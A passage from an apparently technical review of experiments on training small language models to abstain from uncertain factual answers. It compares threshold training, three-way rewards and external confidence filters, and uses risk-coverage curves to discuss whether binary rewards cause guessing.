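Moon also used example replies to teach the released version of OLMo 3 7B to follow a stated threshold. Moon estimated the model's chance of being right on each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The example reply was an answer if this estimate was above the stated threshold and an abstention otherwise. The training prompts stated thresholds of 50% and 90%.

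After training, the model answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at 60% and 1% at 75%, so its score at 75% was no better than if it had answered nothing. Even on questions that the original model got right and where Moon's estimate was above 75%, the trained model abstained about 95% of the time.

Then Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question. Coverage at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 93%. That sentence doesn't permit guessing, so the training had apparently tied abstention to the exact form of the prompt. Stating the rule as a points penalty also changed coverage, to between 32% and 42%, and the model did not become more cautious as the penalty grew.

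Training with four thresholds instead of two fixed part of the problem. Coverage now fell steadily as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The model also scored above zero at thresholds of 40% and 60%, which it had not been trained on. But the same extra sentence brought its coverage back up to 93%.

The two-threshold model also probably learned nothing about its own knowledge. Moon trained a control version on estimates of a different model's chance of being right, and it was about as good at choosing which questions to answer. OLMo had therefore probably learned which questions are hard in general. Qwen2.5-7B, however, chose better when trained on its own estimates than on another model's, and its score at the unseen 75% threshold rose from −5.4 to 8.8 per 100 questions. That result comes from a single training run.

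### Risk-coverage curves

The alternative to training a model to abstain is an outside filter, like the one Moon tried without any training. A filter is hard to compare with a model that abstains by itself, because the two rarely answer the same number of questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 35 wrong. Ranked by confidence, its top 20 answers contain 1 error and its top 50 contain 8. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers shown (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). This model's curve passes through 5% at 20% coverage, 16% at 50% and 35% at 100%. A model that has learned to abstain is usually a single point on the same graph. If it answers half of the questions and gets 12% of those wrong, the fair comparison is with the first model's 16% error rate at 50% coverage, not its 35% at full coverage.

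Unless models are compared at equal coverage, almost any model can look better by answering fewer questions. Withholding half of a model's answers at random halves the number of false answers without improving its decisions about when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model gives many more right answers but also more wrong ones, and it might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

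### Filtering the answers

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL's three-way training with two filters, using three open models and three sets of factual questions answered without documents. One filter measures agreement between several sampled answers. The other is a small classifier, or probe, that uses the model's internal activity. Each filter was set to show answers to the same share of questions as the three-way model. The figures are error rates among the answers shown, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

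| Method | Error rate at equal coverage |
|---|---|
| Three-way reward | 26.9% |
| Original model, filtered by agreement | 31.3% |
| Original model, filtered by probe | 31.5% |
| Binary reward, then filtered by agreement | 27.4% |
| Binary reward, then filtered by probe | 26.0% |

The three-way model beat the filters applied to the original model because its training had also made it more accurate. It was no better than the agreement filter at choosing when to abstain. About 84% of the questions that each declined to answer were ones that the original model had got wrong. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models for accuracy alone and then added a filter, the three-way model's advantage disappeared.

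The probe's small lead over three-way training comes mostly from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. Across three versions of the three-way reward, the probe's error rate was 5 points lower on Qwen3-8B and 0.3 points higher on the other two models.

A filter is much easier to adjust, because changing its threshold changes its coverage immediately. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the three-way models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations. Wei, Yang and colleagues found a much larger change of 18 points for Llama on CRAG, possibly because the retrieved documents in that test gave the model clearer signs of when it could answer.

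Terven and colleagues also got their best results by filtering. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether an answer was right, using 8,000 of the original model's answers to TriviaQA questions. At a threshold of 65%, this judge kept about 41% of the answers, of which 16.2% were wrong. A simpler filter, which asked the original model whether its own answer was true, kept 40%, of which 23.0% were wrong. At 85%, the simpler filter kept only two of 2,000 answers, while the judge kept 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong. Averaged over both thresholds, the judge scored 4.2 per 100 questions, against 0.9 for the model trained on the stated threshold. The judge also trained faster, with three runs taking under two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for 12 runs of reinforcement learning.

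But a filter doesn't make abstention reliable on new kinds of question. On NQ-Open, the judge also scored below zero. Training the model itself may also have advantages at high penalties. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models each trained on one penalty beat a threshold applied outside the model when penalties were high.

### Do binary rewards cause guessing?

In these small models, a binary reward clearly causes guessing. Wei, Yang and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same questions and original models. Coverage was at least 98% with the binary reward and 32% to 63% with the three-way one. This is close to the experiment called for in the review of reasoning models. The result also fits the earlier finding in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that binary rewards in mathematics made models less likely to abstain.

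But the binary reward wasn't the only cause, because the models already answered 84% to 92% of the questions before this training and got about half or more of all the questions wrong. Meta and Alibaba had post-trained them earlier, so the experiment can't show whether that habit came from earlier rewards, human preferences or the example replies.

Answers from a model trained with binary rewards also still contain some information about which of them are doubtful. When Damani and colleagues tested such a model on HotpotQA, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.50, where 1 is perfect). A second model that read the answers scored 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the model trained with the Brier reward. A developer can therefore train for accuracy and still hide many of the bad guesses by using a second model as a filter in the product.

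These experiments don't show how companies train their commercial models. The models tested have at most about 14 billion parameters and were mostly trained on a single reward for short factual questions, whereas companies combine many kinds of training and seldom publish the details. Some companies may already penalise wrong answers. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions without any stated rule, which would be surprising if OpenAI had trained it only with binary rewards. Outsiders could learn much more if a company trained two versions of the same commercial model with different rewards and published how often each abstained.
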